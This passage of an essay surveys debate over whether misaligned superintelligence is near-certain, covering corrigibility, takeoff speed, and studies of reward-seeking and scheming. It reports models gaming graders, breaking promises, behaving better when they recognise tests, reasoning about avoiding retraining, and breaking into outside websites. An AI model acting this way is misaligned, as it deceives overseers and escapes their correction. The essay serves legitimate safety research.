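In this version of the argument, developers' ingenuity adds to the danger because they can always find a patch that looks convincing but fails under pressure. This supports premise 3 better than any argument about ice cream, because it concerns the patches themselves. Its weak point is the inference that, because these patches are shallow, all the patches developers find in time will be shallow too.

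MacAskill questions that step. Bensinger had written that MIRI considers current alignment work insufficient, and that critics often mistake this for the view that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident of this if the claim is only that the work is insufficient. He argued that developers may have help from AIs of nearly human ability, and may gain time by containing misaligned AIs or making deals with them. He has not seen an argument that all of this would make no meaningful difference and that only a worldwide halt could reduce the risk.

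One reader asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. That is a reasonable challenge when deciding whether to take precautions. Bensinger notes that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and MacAskill has himself estimated the risk from AI at between 1 and 10 percent. But the book claims near certainty, and doubt about whether the work will succeed is not evidence that it will fail.

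### How much error is fatal

Developers may not need precise aim if a wide range of AI goals would be safe. MacAskill distinguishes an imperfectly aligned AI, which sometimes fails to do what people want, from one that tries to take over. He sees plenty of evidence that current systems are imperfectly aligned, but little that they try to take over. He also argues that an AI with thoroughly wrong goals need not be dangerous. Suppose a superintelligence values only paperclips but dislikes risk, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to an even chance of twice as much or nothing. It might accept a steady salary from humans rather than gamble on seizing the world.

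MacAskill's co-author on a paper about this idea wrote the utility of such an AI as u = f(Σpᵢ), where pᵢ is what the AI receives at time i and f is strictly concave, so each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The AI values the distant future as much as tomorrow, so its caution does not come from short-sightedness.

The AI's willingness to gamble depends heavily on the shape of f. Suppose the salary totals 9 units and the world a billion. If f is the square root, the AI values the salary at 3 and the world at about 31,600, so it would attempt a takeover with only a one in 10,000 chance of success. If f(x) = x/(1 + x), which never rises above 1, it values the salary at 0.9 and the world at very nearly 1. An AI sure of being paid would then refuse any gamble with less than about a 90 percent chance of success. A moderate dislike of risk therefore gives almost no protection,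 and developers would need to instil an extreme one, and do it accurately.

Harms objects that leaving humans in charge is also risky for the AI, since they might replace it or build a rival. The co-author conceded that the scheme works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion, but found this plausible for moderately powerful AIs, which could meanwhile do useful safety research. Bensinger expects the balance to shift against humans as AIs gain options, and doubts that an AI would keep its promises once it could safely break them.

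Harms had believed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. MacAskill's review made him reconsider corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or shut it down. He now accepts that at least one kind of imperfection may be survivable, because a nearly corrigible AI might not take over even when it could, and its developers could slowly repair its remaining flaws. He still gives developers almost no chance of achieving this without heavy restrictions on the leading companies and far more competence than he sees in them.

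The concession fits a broader argument in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that AIs may well end up with strange, inhuman drives, and that if an AI with even slightly wrong long-term goals could pursue them without limit, the outcome would be roughly worthless to humans. On these premises, present methods cannot produce an AI fit to run the universe unsupervised. But he argues that developers only need AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or copying themselves out of the developers' control.

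Carlsmith thinks such refusals tolerate more error than goals do. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie even if it would prevent five later ones. Two people can define lying slightly differently and both be safe to deal with, because neither is searching for the outcome that scores highest on their definition. He knows of a well-developed argument that human values are fragile in this sense, but of no comparable argument that corrigibility is.

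Carlsmith uses image classifiers as an example of a system that is alien but adequate. Adding the right pattern of static to a picture of a gorilla makes a classifier label it a school bus, though no person would be fooled. Classifiers still handle most new pictures well enough to be useful. An argument that strange behaviour will lead to catastrophe has to show that the behaviour will occur in the situations that matter and will take the form of a grab for power. Carlsmith said in his talk that the book does not show this.

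A questioner there pointed out that the comparison leaves out search. A classifier takes the pictures it is given, whereas a planning AI searches its options for the best one. Two people who agree about everyday choices may disagree sharply about the most extreme plan either can find. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason for concern. An AI with long-term goals and a list of forbidden actions might look for the nearest plan that the list failed to forbid, so the developers would also have to forbid enough of the neighbouring plans. He was not sure how hard that would be.

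Carlsmith would also avoid giving an AI new options and new abilities at the same time. If developers could copy a human brain into a computer, he suggested, they might get to know that person very well before trusting him with something important, but they should not give him an untested intelligence drug on the day they start trusting him. A rapid rise in AI ability would prevent developers from keeping the two changes separate. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than humans. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but if developers have to try it, he wants them to use those early AIs' help to stop depending on it as soon as possible.

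## Whether failures would show in time to be corrected

Carlsmith's precautions help only if developers notice trouble while they can still act on it. According to Premise 4, they won't, because the worst complications appear only once the AI is too capable to correct. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), and Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), both attack this part of the case. Barak was working on alignment at OpenAI at the time. They dispute claims that Yudkowsky and Soares need to get from the evolution analogy to extinction, but neither discusses the analogy itself, so a reader could accept it and still agree with them.

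### Sixteen hours overnight

Collier argues that the book's thesis depends on fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better. She found two sentences about this in the introduction and no defence of the claim that takeoff will be fast. If progress is continuous, she thinks, people will have more than one chance to align a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and she notes that it has spent a good while there.

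Yudkowsky responded that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Harms defends him in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), pointing to the book's story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world. Sable cannot improve itself much until it has control, and Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose. He adds that continuous progress need not be slow. The scenario *AI 2027* extends existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs.

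Replying to Harms, Clara Collier conceded that she had put the point too strongly, but she still thinks Sable's story needs a radical break with earlier systems. In the story, Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and "a new sort of mind begins to think". Another commenter objected that Sable has the same kinds of ability as its predecessors, only more of them, and that the book mentions models from 2024 that already reasoned about avoiding retraining. Collier asked why, in that case, lessons from those models would not help to contain Sable. According to the story, developers contained the earlier models with "clever tricks", which are bound to fail against an AI with deep enough abilities. Collier replied that calling the safeguards shallow and the abilities deep is just a choice of words.

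A story can't settle this, and Collier is right to ask for the missing argument. But her question is less of a problem for someone who thinks the lessons will help but won't be enough. She accepts that people might fail to control superintelligence, but disputes the claim that they will.

Barak thinks a true jump could come only from recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better successor with less computation than the last. Even then, he expects it to take time. If one model took eight months to train and each successor took half as long as the one before, the successors would take 4 + 2 + 1 + … months, or eight months in all. That is much longer than a night, but not very long for finding and fixing a fault nobody has seen before.

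### Windows and Sydney

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as "grown, not crafted" and treat this as a reason to expect strange goals. Barak considers the line between grown and crafted blurred. Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, added over decades. Nobody fully understands it, which is why people keep finding security holes, yet Microsoft can shape it and everyone can use it. Like Belrose and Pope, Barak thinks developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child. He writes that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but nothing like a child becoming an artist after being sent to medical school.

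The Windows example shows that people can manage a system without fully understanding it. But they manage Windows by repairing holes after someone finds them, and premise 4 is about faults that nobody can repair afterwards.

Collier approaches the same distinction from the training data. Today's models learned from text that people wrote, and when they have harmed people, she finds the reasons familiar. Chatbots flatter because flattery keeps users engaged. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Developers have since made such open hostility extremely rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the same point about MIRI's list of AI misbehaviour in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue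 that everything on the list, including a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", fits human drives better than alien ones.

Harms doubts that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, or that it had any. A system that learned to imitate people can indeed produce jealous sentences without being jealous, but this also weakens MIRI's list, because misbehaviour that is such weak evidence about motives can't show that the motives are alien. A reader of the Mechanize essay replied, more usefully, that a human being with superhuman powers would be dangerous too. So the familiar failures count against chapter 4's claim that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, but their familiarity doesn't make a powerful AI safe.

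Collier's last complaint is that Yudkowsky's conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he already expected it to end up with alien values. Collier remembers him arguing that the values would change suddenly while the AI was improving itself, while Harms remembers him arguing that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a procedure for finding them. Harms readily agrees that the danger does not depend on how people build the AI. That makes the conclusion more general, but it also means the argument depends less on AI being "grown, not crafted" than the phrase's place in the book suggests.

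### Bob, the mock dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is crossing the gap between Before, when an AI cannot yet kill everyone, and After, when it can. They argue that whatever keeps the AI from trying must already work when it first gains that ability.

Barak sees no sign of such a sharp line. AI passes the human level in different skills at different times, and people who use AI also become better at defending themselves. If alignment is going badly, he expects increasingly large accidents long before one that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied under the post that before the gap is crossed, people can study what went wrong and improve, but afterward "failure kills the observer". He argued that even if the crossing is smooth, methods developed before it must still work after it.

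MIRI's online resources for the book illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. Because he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Barak answered that there would be many Bobs. Successive generations would work as interns, then senior staff, then managers of other Bobs, and perhaps one would be the real mayor of a town and another would run a province. The book's outcome would require every one of them to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is very unlikely, and that if people fail, it will be after "many shots" and not one.

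A commenter used a simple model to show how smooth progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the model, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once that chance reaches 23 percent. Its ability grows steadily, but its behaviour looks fine for 22 days. Barak objected that many copies of AIs from several companies would be making this calculation, and that some would act too early and get caught.

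Researchers might still learn the wrong lesson from early attempts. Another commenter asked Barak to suppose that AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the AIs below X, which hide their intentions badly, and would have to hope that what they learned still held at Y. Barak agreed that AIs that scheme or collude are among the hardest cases to study, but he thinks research on current models can still produce useful knowledge, even if researchers learn that things are getting worse.

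Harms says that having only one chance is different from having nothing to learn from. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth too late for a second attempt at deflecting it, all previous work on spacecraft would help, but people would still have only one chance. He thinks researchers might learn something from a weak AI's failed takeover attempt, but it would not give them experience with a strong AI.

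The asteroid is already large enough to kill everyone, whereas AIs would have to become that dangerous. Collier argues that even a superintelligence might not be able to take over the world. Biologists told her that the engineering described in takeover stories would need many slow experiments. She expects AIs to pass through a wide range of ability in which they outperform human experts but still cannot defeat humanity on their own. Barnett and colleagues compare AIs in that range to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world.

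If the range is wide, people will have time to learn, but they may not use it. Barak wrote that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

### What would count against the book

Barak calls the book's outlook "anti empirical". Yudkowsky and Soares can set aside any success with present-day AI as evidence from Before. Barnett and colleagues go further and call the theory unfalsifiable. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. They think people should treat friendly AIs the same way, because millions of people use them every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

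The comparison leaves out how much people already know about colleagues. They know from long experience that hardly any humans poison their offices, but nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could profit from betrayal. Under the book's theory, an AI with odd drives and no chance of betraying people successfully would mostly just do its work. That answer is consistent, but it also means that everyday good behaviour can never count for much against the theory.

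In the comments on his post, Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One defender of the book wanted to see models almost never fail at tasks within their abilities, which included almost never lying in their written reasoning, deleting a company's code or worsening a user's psychosis. The defender said that complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, would also count, but added that this would probably not change their overall view. Another reader warned that developers who try to lower the failure rate may only be teaching their models to fail where no one is looking.

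So the charge is partly right, because if misbehaviour supports premise 4 and a lack of misbehaviour may just be concealment, tests of behaviour alone can't refute premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 are easier to test. They imply that training produces drives nobody intended and that developers' repairs will often fail in new situations, and researchers can examine both claims now. Barak said he would move towards the book's view if AIs began to behave in a completely strategic way after passing some threshold, or if a new method produced unlimited intelligence without more computing power.

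### Models that work for the grader

When Barak said that researchers can observe hidden goals, he had in mind a 2025 study he co-wrote. In it, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for scheming, examined how well OpenAI's alignment training reduces scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barak cited the 2025 study as a case in which researchers saw some of this tendency and worked on reducing it. One of his co-authors on that study disagreed with him about what to expect next, writing that as models get better at recognising tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour will by default fall to zero, and that this will look like progress.

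The study gave some support to that worry, because the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A lower rate of covert behaviour in a test can mean either that the model has changed or that it has learned what the testers reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these explanations. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because such a model does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards doing so.

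The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version of the experiment, the first copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The second copy learned the opposite. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

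gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of them each model had been trained to please.

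They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

In a second experiment, the model could complete its task by breaking a promise. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to be dishonest, but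 the belief that honesty would be rewarded made it mostly honest.

This supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because it shows a model whose good behaviour depends on a belief that could turn out to be false. MacAskill's proposal to test AIs in many environments might not expose this dependence, because a reward-seeking model can do well in all of them if it correctly guesses what the grader wants.

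In another respect, the result fits their story badly. Humans learned what evolution had selected them for and still did not care about it, whereas the late o3 version gave more weight to the thing that scored it, as students preparing for an exam often do. That is closer to what the mistaken alien in chapter 4 predicted. The behaviour also grew gradually, in a system that could not take over anything and where researchers could measure it, which is how Barak expects problems to appear.

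The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Training a model to cheat does seem to strengthen the effect. Højmark and colleagues found that such training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, another open model.

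### Predicting what training will favour

Several groups have begun to study why such traits spread, in one case with mathematics from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for the reinforcement learning of language models. In its simplest form, it states that the average level of a trait, z, changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

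where w is the success of each individual, w̄ is the average success, and Cov(w, z) measures how far the trait and success go together. For a language model, the individuals are its possible answers.

Suppose that a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers, and that each round of training gives flattering answers 1.1 times the weight of others. The average weight is then 1.02 and the covariance between flattery and weight is 0.016, so flattery rises by about 1.6 percentage points in the first round. After 50 such rounds, about 97 percent of answers would flatter, even though nobody had set out to reward flattery. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched what happened in real training.

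The equation supports premise 2 better than any comparison with ice cream does, because it shows that unintended traits spread by the same rule in both evolution and training. But it also lets developers see a trait spreading during training, which no one could do for early humans. They have to know which trait to measure, however, and they will not notice a drive that looks like helpfulness throughout training.

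Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar purpose. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers have tested it on a range of models and training methods. They hope it will let developers identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait and remove it, instead of treating the symptom. If this works, it answers Bensinger's complaint that companies only hide the symptoms.

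Some of this research makes the developers' task look harder. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader wants is useful in every task, while habits that suit one task are useless in others. Varying the coin's position would stop the CoinRun agent from simply running to the end of the level. But varying the training of a model that understands that something is scoring it might teach it to look for the scorer.

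How trained systems behave in new situations is also still poorly understood. Researchers lacked a principled way to predict this behavior from an agent's training, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences in over 250 environments that were new to the agents. That gap matches the book's description of the field, although researchers can work on this kind of problem with harmless agents.

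Good traits can spread as well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved its models on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, which also became harder to push into bad behaviour with a hostile persona. They got much weaker results on other models, and suspect that their training data were not good enough or that newer models had less room to improve. These results are evidence against the view that alignment training produces only shallow patches, but they don't show whether the improvement would survive in a model that recognised the tests.

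Failures outside the laboratory have become more serious but not catastrophic. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models doing internal security tests had broken into outside websites several times. Sam, in the newsletter *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (2026), writes that these incidents can be read either as careless security by the companies or as models escaping their makers' control. Either way, they are the kind of warning Barak predicted. The companies have since called for a coordinated slowdown.

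Later warnings may be harder to see. *Apollo Update May 2026* announced that Apollo Research was moving its main effort from testing current models to studying how scheming arises, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In September 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse, and called for action before models learn to hide deception.
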